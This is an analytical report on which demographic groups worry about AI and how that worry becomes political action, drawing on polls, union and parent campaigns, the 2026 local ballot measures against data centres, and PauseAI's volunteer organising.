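Women worry about AI more than men do, and young adults expect more harm from it than pensioners do. But the groups that worry most are not always the ones that follow the subject closely or vote. A campaign seeking action needs to know how much each group worries, how closely it follows AI, and how likely it is to vote.

### Women, graduates and high earners

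Quinnipiac University published its March 2026 results separately by sex, education and household income. The last two columns of the table combine its "very" and "somewhat" answers.

| Group | Very concerned about AI | Very or somewhat concerned | Very or somewhat excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 32% | 73% | 40% |
| Women | 44% | 87% | 31% |
| Four-year college degree | 39% | 86% | 43% |
| No four-year degree | 38% | 77% | 31% |
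| Household income under $50,000 | 40% | 79% | 29% |
| $50,000 to $100,000 | 39% | 84% | 35% |
| $100,000 to $200,000 | 39% | 83% | 36% |
| Over $200,000 | 31% | 76% | 52% |

The poll's margin of error is 3.3 points for all adults and larger for any subgroup. If men and women each made up half the sample, the margin for either would be nearly 5 points, so the 12-point gap in the first column is very unlikely to be chance. *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), a Seismic Foundation press release about a survey in five countries, reported a much larger gap, with women 2.2 times more concerned than men, but it doesn't give the percentages behind that ratio. In Quinnipiac's poll, women were 1.4 times as likely as men to be very concerned, and 1.2 times as likely to be very or somewhat concerned.

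Graduates were more likely than other adults to be concerned about AI, and also more likely to be excited about it. A leaflet that treats AI as worthless would probably annoy many of them, even though they share the worry behind it. The richest households stood out mainly for their excitement. They may also be a little less worried, but if they made up a tenth of the sample, their margin of error would be about 10 points, which is too wide to confirm a small difference. Similar shares of white-collar (71%) and blue-collar (73%) workers thought AI would reduce job opportunities.

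Figures by race are scarcer. Change Research's *Americans Feel AI's Impact and Worry About the Future* (2026) surveyed 1,741 voters in February, with an overall margin of error of 2.5 points. It found that 67% of Hispanic voters, 67% of Asian American and Pacific Islander voters, 61% of Black voters and 55% of white voters said AI had made their lives different. Among those who had noticed a change, 51% of Asian American and Pacific Islander voters called it mostly positive, compared with 31% of both Black and white voters. The 51% figure may come from very few people. If Asian American and Pacific Islander voters made up 5% of the sample, only about 58 of them would have noticed a change, and the margin of error would be around 14 points.

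The same poll suggests that campaigns relying on hostility to big technology companies may appeal less to Black voters than to white voters. The share who viewed Google favourably exceeded the share who viewed it unfavourably by 33 points among Black voters and 9 points among white voters.

### Younger people expect more harm, but older people want rules too

The Annenberg Public Policy Center broke down its June–July survey results by age and by how often people had used AI in the past month. It gave a margin of error of 3.5 points for the full sample but none for the subgroups. The subgroup margins below are estimates that assume the survey's weighting affected each group equally.

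| Group | People | Estimated margin | Expect AI to harm the US | Government has done too little | Heard "a lot" or "a great deal" about AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–29 | 213 | ±9 | 47% | 74% | 57% |
| Aged 30–49 | 521 | ±6 | 42% | 64% | 50% |
| Aged 50–64 | 292 | ±7 | 40% | 67% | 36% |
| Aged 65 and over | 289 | ±7 | 30% | 70% | 28% |
| Did not use AI | 253 | ±8 | 54% | 71% | 26% |
| Light users | 583 | ±5 | 40% | 70% | 33% |
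| Heavy users | 483 | ±6 | 29% | 63% | 65% |

The 17-point gap between the youngest and oldest groups on harm is larger than chance would normally produce, and Annenberg found a 21-point gap in the spring. An ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll of 2,545 adults in October also found that younger adults were more negative, with 65% of those under 30 calling AI bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over, The Pulse of NH reported. The Associated Press and the research centre NORC also found more concern among people under 30 than among those 60 or older, according to Boston 25 News.

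Polls seem to disagree about how closely views of AI follow age, probably in large part because their questions are worded differently. In Quinnipiac's poll, 78% of Generation Z (its youngest group, born from 1997 to 2008) and 82% of baby boomers were at least somewhat concerned about AI. CBS News wrote in September that views of AI did not closely follow age, and that people who expected AI to take jobs were more pessimistic about it in other ways. An older person can worry about AI as much as a younger one does and still expect it to do more good than harm, perhaps because of its medical uses. In Annenberg's spring survey, 63% of people over 65 expected AI to help medical research, compared with 43% of those under 30.

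Among voters who expected AI to bring change, those over 65 were not meaningfully more likely than voters of all ages to think it would be mostly negative (44% compared with 43%), though Change Research described the older voters as the most negative about what AI would bring next.

Opinion on regulation hardly varies with age. In Annenberg's survey, people over 65 were the least likely to expect harm from AI but about as likely as people under 30 to say the government had done too little to regulate it. Campaigners who look for support only among pessimists would overlook many older people who already agree with them.

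People who don't use AI were far more likely than heavy users to expect harm. It's unclear whether using AI reassures people or whether people who distrust it avoid it. Even among heavy users, 63% wanted the government to do more to regulate AI and 60% opposed new data centres in their area. People who feel well informed about AI also tend to worry more. In Quinnipiac's poll, half of the people who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything.

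Young adults worry more about AI's effect on the job market as a whole than on their own work. In Annenberg's summer survey, 69% of adults under 30 expected AI to harm employment, more than in any other age group. But in its spring survey, only 29% of them were worried about losing their own job or hours, compared with 44% of people aged 30 to 49. Among those with jobs, the shares were about a third and just under half. A campaign about job losses might therefore do better among people in mid-career, who are more likely to have a mortgage and a trade they have spent years learning.

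In Britain, age and class may matter less. Diffusion's *UK AI Compass Report* surveyed 2,774 adults, with extra samples of ethnic-minority voters, and found views "broadly consistent across demographics". Diane, a former teacher in Lancashire who joined one of its focus groups, said of AI, "It's for those people up there, it's not for us."

### The most worried are not the likeliest to vote

It is harder to say which groups give AI the most weight when they vote. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), 44% of registered voters called AI very important to their vote, ranking it eleventh of 16 issues. Pew broke that figure down only by which party's candidate voters preferred, so it doesn't show whether women or young people rated AI as more important.

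The last column of the Annenberg table, which shows how much each group had heard about AI, is a partial substitute, because members of an issue public follow their subject. Young adults and heavy users had heard the most. People who never used AI had heard the least but were the most likely to expect harm. They may be hard to recruit, because a campaign would have to get their attention before asking them for anything. The measure is imperfect because people can hear about AI without caring about it, as with a software engineer who hears about it all day but may not consider it when she votes.

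Turnout also affects how many worried voters each age group contains. In the Census Bureau's survey after the 2024 presidential election, about 48% of citizens aged 18 to 24 said they had voted, compared with about 75% of those 65 and over. If half of adults under 30 and three-quarters of those over 65 vote, and worried people in each age group vote as often as everyone else, Annenberg's results give the following numbers for every 1,000 adults.

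| | Aged 18–29 | Aged 65 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to harm the US | 470 | 300 |
| Expect harm and vote | 235 | 225 |
| Say the government has done too little | 740 | 700 |
| Say so and vote | 370 | 525 |

The young group's lead in pessimism almost disappears, and on regulation the older group has many more voters. A campaign trying to influence an election should therefore spend much of its time on people who are only moderately worried. The balance may be different for a march, because a student can often give up a Saturday more easily than a parent can, and a 75-year-old may not be able to walk the route.

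Older people may respond best to concerns about how AI affects others. In Trippenbach and colleagues' test of 18 messages, people over 65 with adult children were the most receptive to messages about children and jobs. People aged 25 to 34 responded most strongly to messages about inequality, and those aged 35 to 44 were more attentive to mental health. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since they come from subgroups of a sample of 1,063.

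### Tech-Positive Urbanites and World Guardians

The Seismic Foundation tried to find people who were both worried and politically active. It surveyed about 10,000 people in five countries, showing them fifteen pairs of opposing statements and asking them to place themselves on a scale between the two statements in each pair.

Trippenbach and colleagues describe how Seismic grouped people by their answers. Because some questions overlapped, the analysts first used principal component analysis to combine related answers into a smaller set of indices. Without this step, five questions about the economy would have counted five times as much as one about children. The analysts then used a Gaussian mixture model, which treats the population as a number of overlapping clusters and estimates each person's probability of belonging to each one. They settled on 20 clusters, trying to balance close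 fit against complexity. They assigned each person to the most probable cluster, so someone with a 40% chance of belonging to one cluster and a 35% chance of belonging to another counted entirely as a member of the first.

From the 20 groups, Seismic picked five whose members were more worried about AI, or felt their jobs were more exposed to it, and were more inclined to take civic action. The press release calls them the Tech-Positive Urbanites, Globalist Guardians, Anxious Alarmists, Diverse Dreamers and Stressed Strivers. Trippenbach and colleagues focus on the first two and call the Globalist Guardians "World Guardians".

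Tech-Positive Urbanites are well educated, follow the news and join protests much more often than the average citizen. They use AI often and may trust it to manage their money, but they are very worried about their own jobs, which are mostly mid-level office work. They are twice as likely as the average respondent to say AI could soon do almost everything in their job.

World Guardians are more affluent, slightly older and lean socially progressive. They vote and sign petitions. They feel fairly secure in their own jobs but worry about future generations, and 60% say AI has too little regulation, the highest share of any segment. Seismic estimated the two groups at 20.2 million and 31.2 million people across the five countries.

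Seismic chose these people partly because they seemed inclined to act, so the claim that they are especially likely to act is partly circular. Choosing the highest-scoring of 20 groups also tends to exaggerate how willing they are to act. If all 20 were equally willing, a few would still score high by chance in one survey and closer to the average in the next. A typical segment has about 500 people, or about 100 per country, so chance could easily affect the scores. It is also hard to check whether a World Guardian in Poland resembles one in Ohio.

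People's reports of what they have done are better evidence than their statements about what they would do, but both come from the same survey, and people overstate their civic involvement. As the climate research showed, stated willingness to protest can be many times higher than attendance. The segments are therefore more reliable for ranking which groups are likely to act than for forecasting how many people will. A habitual protester is probably more likely to join an AI march than someone who has never been to a march, but 20 million Urbanites are unlikely to turn up. World Guardians also care a lot about climate change, so an AI campaign would compete for time they already give to other causes.

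Seismic could test the segments by inviting random members of the two groups, and random people from outside them, to the same event and counting who came. Even if the segments passed, a campaign would find them awkward to use because it can't tell from a list of email addresses who is a World Guardian. Union branches and congregations are easier to find because they are listed in the phone book.

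### Recruiting a whole group at once

The sociologist Anthony Oberschall argued in *Social Conflict and Social Movements* (1973) that movements grow quickly by recruiting groups that are already organised, and rarely by recruiting isolated individuals. Scholars call this bloc recruitment. The Montgomery bus boycott, for example, drew supporters through Black churches.

An organised group helps with several of the problems that stop sympathisers from taking part, since its members already know one another and some of them know how to run a meeting. Suppose a campaign wants 200 people at a public hearing. If one in 1,000 people who see an advert comes, the advert has to reach 200,000 people. A union branch with 4,000 members can also supply 200 if one member in 20 comes, and the campaign needs to persuade only the branch's leaders, who then recruit the members.

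The drawback is that the group keeps its own aims and can leave as quickly as it joined, perhaps because an employer has met its demands. Its leaders may also commit members who disagree with them. Groups that have already acted on AI show how strong blocs can be and how far their demands can differ from those of AI-risk campaigns.

### Writers, performers, nurses and teachers

Hollywood's unions asked the most of their members. About 11,500 screenwriters in the Writers Guild of America struck for 148 days in 2023, partly to keep studios from using AI to replace them or cut their pay. Under the contract that ended the strike, AI cannot count as a writer and studios cannot force writers to use it. The contract did not settle whether companies may train AI on writers' scripts. SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, struck for 118 days the same year and won rules on consent and payment for digital copies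 of performers. Only about 38% of its members voted on the deal, and 78% of those voted in favor. Some critics in the union thought the deal left too much room for wholly artificial actors.

These strikes were also about pay and streaming, so they can't show how many people would have stopped work over AI alone. A later strike by video-game performers in SAG-AFTRA is better evidence, because protection from AI was the main point still in dispute when it began in July 2024. The performers were on strike against the big game companies for almost a year. Their new contract requires consent for digital replicas and lets performers suspend that consent during a strike.

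A strike hurts the employer directly, unlike a letter to Congress. The free-rider problem was also smaller because the performers stood to gain personally and their union could organise the sacrifice. But the result protects only people who work under the contract and does not address the safety of the most powerful models.

Nurses' demands are closer to those of AI-risk campaigns. National Nurses United, the largest American union of registered nurses, wants hospitals to show that an AI system is safe before they use it on patients, and it wants nurses to be able to overrule it. In April 2024 its California affiliate brought hundreds of nurses to a protest outside a Kaiser Permanente hospital in San Francisco. The protest drew press coverage, but that August Kaiser still announced an AI note-taking tool for doctors at its 40 hospitals. Campaigners ask AI companies for nearly the same proof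 of safety, so nurses could support a law on testing models before release without changing their principles.

Teachers' unions have many members but have not always wanted to confront AI companies. The American Federation of Teachers, with about 1.8 million members, wants teachers to decide how AI enters the classroom. In July 2025 it announced a training academy, funded with $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, that aims to reach 400,000 educators in five years. In this case, the union asked members to take a course. The course may make teachers better able to argue with a school board about AI, or more comfortable with the companies' products. A union that takes the companies' money may also find it harder to campaign against them, although it can still support regulation.

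### Churches and parents

Churches have often spoken about AI but have asked little of their members. In 2023 the Southern Baptist Convention, whose churches had about 13 million members, passed a resolution urging government and industry to develop AI with great care. It asked ordinary believers to use the tools honestly. Two prominent evangelicals, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, went further in a May 2025 letter to President Trump that warned against a race to build autonomous machines smarter than humans. Pope Leo XIV, elected that month, said he chose his name partly because of AI, since Leo XIII had responded to the industrial revolution.

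These statements give a local campaigner a respectable way to start a conversation with a pastor, but church leaders don't recruit a congregation as a bloc just by issuing a statement. A congregation would be acting as a bloc if, for example, it set aside half an hour after a service for members to write to their representative.

Parents have had more visible results with far fewer people. Megan Garcia, a Florida mother, sued the chatbot company Character.AI in 2024 after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. She and Adam Raine's father testified before a Senate subcommittee in September 2025. The next month, Character.AI said it would stop people under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots, and California passed a law requiring companion chatbots to have procedures for responding to users who talk about suicide. The governor vetoed a stricter bill sponsored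 by the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media.

It is hard to say how much the parents' testimony contributed, since Character.AI also faced lawsuits and regulators. But the case did not depend on turning out a crowd, because a few bereaved families had evidence and a story that were hard for lobbyists to dismiss. Participants in Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups repeatedly brought up both boys, so the families also reached people who had never joined any group. Other parents can't copy this and shouldn't have to; a school parents' association is a more ordinary route for them. Ruth, the invented bookkeeper, might ask hers to demand that the school explain which chatbots its pupils use, a demand small enough to win by the end of term.

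### Who belongs to the campaigns already

Reliable figures on the age, race, income or occupation of members of AI-risk campaigns are hard to find. Press profiles show some variety among members, including Emma, a bartender in Pull The Plug, but reporters tend to choose people who make a good story.

Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that people already active on AI safety are unusual in having been moved to act by warnings of death. If so, they are poor judges of what will move other people, and a message that excites them at a planning meeting may not interest union members. Recruiting through friends makes this worse, because a group may take every like-minded new member as proof that its message works.

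A campaign could use its sign-up form to ask people which other organisations they belong to. If 20 of its 300 local members turn out to be nurses, those nurses can raise AI at their own union meeting, where an outside campaigner would need an invitation.

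## How did opposition to data centres become votes?

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten American states decided 41 local ballot measures about data centres, and the side favouring less development won 40. The count comes from *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), written for Ballotpedia, which tracks American elections. This is the clearest case so far of a worry connected with AI turning into political action, although many voters were concerned about something other than AI.

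### From Memphis to the midterms

The opposition began as separate disputes over individual sites. Mother Jones traces much of it to Memphis, Tennessee, where Black-led groups such as Memphis Community Against Pollution challenged the pollution from a data centre owned by Elon Musk's xAI and the lack of public oversight. They were continuing an older fight about which communities have to live beside dirty industry. Later groups may owe little to Memphis directly, since many formed when a developer proposed a data centre near their members' homes.

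By November 2025, data centres had become an issue in state elections. Abigail Spanberger won the governorship of Virginia after calling on technology companies to pay their "fair share" towards the power grid, and Mikie Sherrill won in New Jersey with a similar promise. In Georgia, two Democrats unseated Republicans on the commission that sets electricity rates. Goldman (2025) warned in *The under-the-radar factor that helped Democrats win* that no exit poll had yet tied these votes to data centres. Still, electricity prices gave candidates a way to raise the issue with people who lived nowhere near one.

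Opponents then put data centres on the ballot. In April 2026, voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, voted 2,710 to 1,371 to make the city ask them before creating large tax-financed development districts, which cities also use for data centres. A residents' group had collected 1,000 signatures to force the vote, according to Route Fifty's *Data centers hit the ballot this year* (2026). Monterey Park, California, banned data centres outright in June. Amy Wong, a local organiser, told Governing that future city councils could not overturn the ban, even if developers paid to elect friendlier members.

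Opinion was shifting over the same months, and by summer 61% of Annenberg's panel opposed a data centre in their own area. In an August poll by the news site Heatmap, 75% were opposed, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban*. The two pollsters may have asked different questions, so opposition did not necessarily rise between the polls.

### 41, 45 or 47 measures

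News reports after the election gave different totals for the number of ballot measures on data centres. Many outlets used the figure of 45 from Redbud Consulting's results tracker, *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The tracker combined Ballotpedia's list with another organisation's, county records and local reporting, and included any measure whose question was about data centres, even an advisory one. The total can also depend on what counts as a single measure. Ohio had 21 questions in 18 communities because Wilmington had four, one for each parcel of land in the same dispute.

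Two counts of data centre ballot measures reached 47, but they cover different periods. WOWO reported that the Ohio Capital Journal counted 47 measures on ballots nationwide in November, with two results still outstanding. Ballotpedia counted 47 for 2026 up to 13 November. The side opposing development won 46 of those, according to *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026).

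None of these totals changes the result much, but a record of 40 out of 41 exaggerates how easily a new campaign would win. Towns where few people object rarely hold a vote, and failed petitions aren't counted. Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* records that opponents in Joplin, Missouri, submitted about 2,800 signatures when they needed about 5,000. On the other hand, 13 of the 40 wins came from voters rejecting proposals that would have helped developers, as Mills noted, and the margins were wide. The 11 bans in Ohio passed with an average of about 73% of the vote.

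The exception in November was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 940 people, where 325 of 430 voters rejected a proposal for independent reviews and public hearings on large industrial projects (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer’*). Construction of a data centre had already begun, about three weeks after residents first heard of it. Opponents lost again on 1 December, when voters in Clarksville, Arkansas, approved up to $55 billion in bonds for a data centre that was also under construction (Platt, 2026, *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*). That vote did not directly decide whether the centre would be built. According to an earlier report, *Mixed opinions, limited information about $6.6 billion data center* (Platt, 2026), opposition in Clarksville had begun only after developers started clearing trees.

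People may see little point in voting against a building that is already going up, but that can't be the whole explanation. Meta, the owner of Facebook, was already building in Piqua, Ohio, when voters there backed a limit by about two to one. Votes were also scheduled for December in Hollis, Maine, on a 180-day pause, and in Mandan, North Dakota, on a ban on data centres above 25 megawatts.

### Piqua, step by step

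Piqua's city commission approved Meta's data centre in November 2025 by an emergency vote, which let it skip the usual three readings, according to WYSO's *Across Southwest Ohio, voters pushed back against data centers* (2026). The $1 billion project was planned for 600 acres of city land. The city promised new tax revenue for the schools and 100 permanent jobs paying an average of $100,000 a year, according to WHIO-TV's *Protesters voice opposition to Meta data center in Piqua*.

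Residents objected to the likely effect on electricity bills and water, and to how the commission had made its decision. WVXU's *Piqua voters reject data centers, recall city commissioners* (2026) quotes one voter, Marty Pollock, who said it felt "like it was done sneakily". Paul Simmons, a commissioner who had voted against the project, said that people who spoke at meetings "had been ignored, made fun of, treated horribly". Residents now had specific officials to be angry with, and research on protest suggests that this kind of anger makes people more likely to act than fear does.

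A residents' group called Save Piqua then collected signatures to amend the city charter, the town's basic law, to forbid data centres that draw more than 25 megawatts of power at their peak. Through separate petitions, it sought recall votes to remove three of the five commissioners, including the mayor, before their terms ended. Kimbe Lange, a member of the group, said in WHIO-TV's *Special election in Piqua to address Meta data center and council recalls* (2026) that as many Democrats as Republicans were signing.

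The group filed the recall petition on 10 September, 54 days before the midterm elections. Piqua's charter requires a recall election between 40 and 60 days after filing, on the same day as any other election in that period, according to WYSO's *Piqua special recall election has its roots in a data center dispute* (2026). If the group had filed two weeks earlier or three weeks later, the midterms would have fallen outside that period, and the recall's supporters would have had to get people to vote on a day with no other election.

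To vote on the recall, people had to collect a second ballot from the other side of the polling station, or apply for it separately if they voted by post. More than 70% of those who cast one voted to remove each commissioner, while 67% of voters supported the charter amendment. People angry with the commission were probably the most willing to collect the extra ballot, so these figures don't show that the recall was more popular than the amendment.

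The next day the city said it was unclear whether the amendment would affect Meta's project. Residents had already arranged another vote on the same part of the charter, for 2 February 2027.

### A text that other towns could copy

Conserve Ohio, a coalition of lawyers and other residents, had already proposed Piqua's 25-megawatt limit as an amendment to the state constitution. The amendment needed 413,487 valid signatures by 1 July to go before voters in 2026, and it did not qualify. But the coalition also helped more than a dozen communities draft their own measures, according to WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio*, and nine communities passed measures modelled on the statewide text.

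The local campaigns succeeded first partly because they needed far fewer signatures. Wilmington's residents needed 1,122 valid signatures to challenge the rezoning of land there, so a few dozen volunteers could collect them in a few weeks. Conserve Ohio needed nearly 370 times as many to qualify statewide.

Amateur campaigners are also less likely to make legal mistakes if they start from a shared text that has already survived a challenge. Wilmington's residents gathered enough signatures for a second, stricter measure, but the Ohio Supreme Court kept it off the ballot because one clause would have let residents sue over zoning violations. In Marana, Arizona, the town clerk rejected about 2,800 signatures because the petitions lacked legal descriptions of the properties.

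The limit is easy to explain to voters. According to National Law Review, a threshold of 20 to 25 megawatts allows what most people would regard as a normal data centre but blocks the enormous "hyperscale" sites. Campaigners could therefore tell worried voters that they were not trying to ban all data centres. National Law Review also reports that critics doubt the threshold has a clear technical basis.

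Other towns have found that they cannot copy every tactic. In December, residents of Union, Ohio, handed in about twice the signatures they needed for a charter amendment banning data centres. They also wanted to recall three council members, but Union's charter allows a recall only at the next municipal primary or general election, probably in November 2027. All three members will be up for re-election that day anyway, as WHIO-TV's *Citizens working to recall city officials over Montgomery County data center* (2026) reported.

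### What a data centre has that AI risk lacks

Many people who had never taken political action on AI could vote on a data centre with little effort. The table compares Piqua's dispute with the position of someone who worries about AI risk in general.

| | Piqua's data centre | AI risk in general |
|---|---|---|
| Where it is | 600 acres inside the city | Mostly in distant laboratories and computer networks |
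| Who decides | Five commissioners | Company executives, Congress and foreign governments |
| When | 3 November 2026 | No agreed date |
| What it may cost | Higher bills, water, noise | A wide range of harms, many of them still forecasts |
| Who else is affected | Neighbours | Almost everyone, most of them strangers |
| What a supporter has to do | Mark a ballot | Write, donate, march or organise |

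Most of the towns had all of these advantages at once, so it is hard to tell which mattered most. An election in Mercer County, Kentucky, offers some evidence on how much living near the site matters. Katrina Sexton, a Democrat, ran for the state legislature there in 2024 and lost to Kim King, a Republican, by nearly 50 points. In 2026, after becoming a prominent critic of a data centre proposed for the small city of Burgin, she lost to King by 17 points.

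Sexton's vote rose most in the precinct that included the proposed site. King had won it by 43 points in 2024, but Sexton took more than 55% of the vote. She also improved substantially in the rest of Mercer County, but far less outside it, according to WVXU's *Data centers loomed large in local elections* (2026). Democrats gained across the country that year, which could explain some of her improvement everywhere, but it can't easily explain why her gains dropped so steeply at the county line when voters on both sides had the same two candidates.

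Local popularity alone is a poor explanation for Sexton's result in Burgin, where she lives, because she had lost every precinct by a wide margin two years earlier. She spent less than $10,000 and thought she could have competed in the neighbouring counties with more time and money. The evidence doesn't show whether people voted on the data centre because it was nearby or because Sexton had reached them in person.

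Organisers had to create some of the advantages in the table. Piqua residents had no deadline or question to vote on until Save Piqua circulated petitions, and more than half of the November measures began as citizens' initiatives, Mother Jones reported. Collecting signatures can be hard. In Coweta County, Georgia, where volunteers stood in car parks through the summer, officials verified 11,065 signatures, 94 more than the vote required, according to CBS News' *Coweta County data center referendum petition moves to special election*.

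So a few residents did demanding work that made it easy for thousands of others to take part. Campaigners on AI risk can sometimes offer people a similarly easy way to help, such as calling one legislator before a particular vote, but they usually can't let people decide the issue themselves.

### How candidates used the issue

Candidates noticed the anger well before November, and two challengers who campaigned on it won. In Ohio, the Democrat Sherrod Brown spent millions of dollars on summer ads calling Senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers", according to Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election*. Husted had courted the industry as lieutenant governor. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa accused Governor Greg Abbott of turning the state into the "wild west of data centers", and Abbott, who had once boasted of the state's AI industry, began to call for restrictions in rural areas.

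Republicans used the issue too. In Wyoming, Chuck Gray won a primary for the House of Representatives after advertisements that promised to "stop data centers". Stacy Garrity accused Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, of "rolling out the red carpet" for developers. Shapiro then imposed new rules on developers and was re-elected. Abbott also changed position but lost, so it is unclear from these two races whether changing position late helps.

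It is also unclear how many votes the issue brought Brown or Hinojosa, because the exit poll's importance ratings can't show whether anyone changed sides. CBS News found that most people who opposed data centres voted Democratic, and that most Republicans opposed having one in their own area but still voted mainly for Republican candidates. Many of them evidently didn't think a data centre was reason enough to abandon their party, and they could oppose it on a local measure while still voting for a Republican senator.

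Data centres were also an issue in smaller races. The League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group, spent $300,000 on digital advertisements in Alabama that blamed the data-centre boom for rising utility bills. The advertisements targeted Rhett Marques, a Republican, who lost to a sitting congressman. In Burgin, a group called Community Growth Action spent hundreds of dollars on leaflets for a mayoral candidate who supported annexing the land for the data centre. He was the only candidate printed on the ballot, but 273 residents wrote in his opponent, Joe Monroe, who won with 75% of the vote.

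The campaign group Data Center Resistance says technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigners by about 100 to 1 nationwide. The group had an interest in making the gap look large. The ratio can't have held everywhere, because in Monterey Park the developer withdrew before the vote and nobody formally campaigned against the ban.

### Did people vote against AI or against higher bills?

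In the CBS exit poll, voters who thought AI would help society were more open to a local data centre. This suggests that some of the opposition to data centres was opposition to AI itself, but doesn't prove it. Someone who distrusts large technology companies could dislike both their AI and their data centres, and someone whose electricity bill has gone up could blame AI for the increase.

Annenberg's panel turned against local data centres without becoming more pessimistic about AI, so growing alarm about AI probably wasn't the main reason opposition grew. A longstanding dislike of AI could still have made its members quicker to object once a site was proposed nearby. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford University, thinks broader anxiety about AI influenced how people saw data centres, though he also considers the complaints about bills and water reasonable.

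Cygnal's Brent Buchanan heard something similar in focus groups. Participants called data centres "soulless" places where "nobody actually works", and some wondered whether companies would use them for surveillance. When told that data centres also run satellite navigation and Netflix, some asked why companies should build more if those services already worked well. The question is sensible, because AI is the main reason companies are building new data centres. Still, focus groups are small, and Buchanan was describing the most memorable remarks.

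When canvassers asked people what bothered them, they mostly heard about money. Jamil Davis, who knocked on doors in northern Florida for the group Black Voters Matter, said that utility bills and data centres came up almost every time. Few opponents in The Conversation's survey expressed a broad distrust of AI, either. People who fear AI may complain about water instead because it sounds more respectable at a council meeting. But a campaigner would be rash to assume that everyone who mentions water is privately worried about superintelligence.

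Voters in Piqua and nearby Urbana approved strict limits on data centres despite companies' offers of money. Seven large technology companies had already pledged to pay for the power and grid improvements that their projects need. Meta had promised Piqua $8 million for its emergency services, and a developer had offered Urbana $50 million to settle a lawsuit. Voters may not have believed the promises, or they may have cared more about farmland, noise and the way officials had treated them than about their bills, so the results don't show that AI was the real objection.

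Several of the organisers say they have nothing against AI. Angela Huffman, the president of the farming group Farm Action, helped lead the opposition in Upper Sandusky, Ohio, where nearly 77% voted for a ban. She told reporters that she did not oppose AI or development in general, only an industry that had not considered local people. Kristin Wade, who gathered signatures in Coweta County, works in technology and thinks data centres are necessary. She objects to the county's decision to rezone conservation land for one, and would prefer them built in industrial areas.

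Wade would have what she wanted if the developers moved to an industrial estate 30 miles away, but someone who fears losing control of AI would gain nothing, because the company could train the same models there. Both might vote for a pause in AI development, but a campaigner should not count Wade as a supporter without asking her.

### After the vote

The most committed activists have carried on so far. Quintin Koger Kidd, who led Wilmington's successful referendum, plans to collect signatures again for the measure that the court blocked, this time without the offending clause. Conserve Ohio is aiming for the statewide ballot in 2027. Beth Corea, who organised against the Burgin data centre, ran for the city council while pregnant and won. She had never run for office before, and serving on the council takes far more time than voting against a data centre.

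But these people were leaders, and reporters interviewed them within weeks of the election, so their plans are weak evidence about the thousands of others who signed a petition or voted. Many voters had other priorities even on election day. Cara Fry, a voter in Piqua, told WVXU that her most important issues were two local taxes, one for mental health services and one for parks.

The activists also still have work to do, which makes it easier to stay involved. Ohio's new limits will probably let most projects that already have permits go ahead, so Piqua's residents still have Meta's project nearby. The research on protest found that pride in a victory can make people readier to act again, but they also need something to act on, and a group that stops its data centre completely may have less reason to keep meeting.

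A campaign for safety tests on AI models could next gauge the Ohio petition volunteers' interest in AI itself by asking their groups to invite them to a meeting about the tests and counting how many come. The campaign would be wise to start with the volunteers who had complained about AI as well as their bills. Wade's group has the more immediate job of getting people in Coweta County to vote on 12 January 2027, when there will be no race for governor or senator to draw them to the polls.

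## What do campaigns on AI risk ask people to do, and how many do it?

Campaigns on AI risk ask people to write letters, march, join a local group or, in a few cases, go on hunger strike. They can rarely ask people to vote on a particular day, as the volunteers in Coweta County can, because there is seldom a relevant ballot. The published figures range from a handful of hunger strikers to almost 200,000 messages, and most of these figures come from the campaigns themselves.

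### What the most active groups do differently

For her book *How Organizations Develop Activists* (2014), the political scientist Hahrie Han compared local chapters of two American associations, one of doctors and one of environmentalists, to learn why some got far more work out of their members than others. Some chapters relied on people she called lone wolves, who did the work themselves and tried to win by providing information. Others mobilised, asking as many people as possible for quick acts such as signing a petition. Organising meant training members to take on responsibility, giving them work that depended on other members, and coaching them through it. The most active chapters combined mobilising with organising.

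The main drawback of organising is the time it takes. Suppose a chapter leader wants to meet a member of Congress. She could do it alone in an hour, or she could ask Ruth, the invented bookkeeper from Ohio, to book the meeting and do most of the talking. That might take six hours of preparation and go less well, but Ruth could then run the next meeting without her, and perhaps teach somebody else. The leader also gives up some control, because Ruth may not say what the leader would have said.

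In theory, organising can make a group grow quickly. If ten organisers each train two more people every year, and everyone they train does the same, there will be 270 organisers after three years. If half of all the organisers leave at the end of each year, there will be about 34. A campaign that organises therefore depends heavily on keeping people, whereas one that only sends out petitions can replace the signers it loses.

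### PauseAI's route from a chat server to a local group

PauseAI has the most explicit plan for organising. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, Da Rui and Maxime Fournes describe a system in which organisers train new ones, and cite Han for the claim that this builds deeper and longer-lasting power. Fournes is PauseAI's chief executive, and the two were appealing for donations in summer 2026, so they had a reason to present the group's figures favourably.

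PauseAI began in 2023 as a server on Discord, an online chat service. Volunteers then started groups in their own countries by handing out flyers or contacting politicians. In earlier years, a chapter or local group sometimes folded because one or two people had moved away or become busy. PauseAI Germany now has a routine for founding local groups. Once someone offers to lead, often from circles already concerned about AI safety, a full-time volunteer helps plan a first event, travels to the city and hands out flyers with the local members. The new group then joins a monthly call with the others, and the national chapter keeps it going if its leader leaves.

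PauseAI also trains volunteers at conferences called PauseCon. About 80 people from 15 countries attended the one in Brussels in February 2026, and within weeks some of them had founded PauseAI Belgium. But people willing to travel abroad for training would probably have done more anyway.

By the summer, PauseAI had more than 15 national groups, and around 200 people were applying to volunteer each month. The French chapter had over 100 paying members and had started ten local groups since December. Da Rui and Fournes do not say how many applicants go on to do regular work, which would be a better measure of organising, but they write that people are arriving faster than the federation can take them in. If each applicant needed two and a half hours of conversation and training, 200 applicants would take 500 hours a month, or about three full-time employees.

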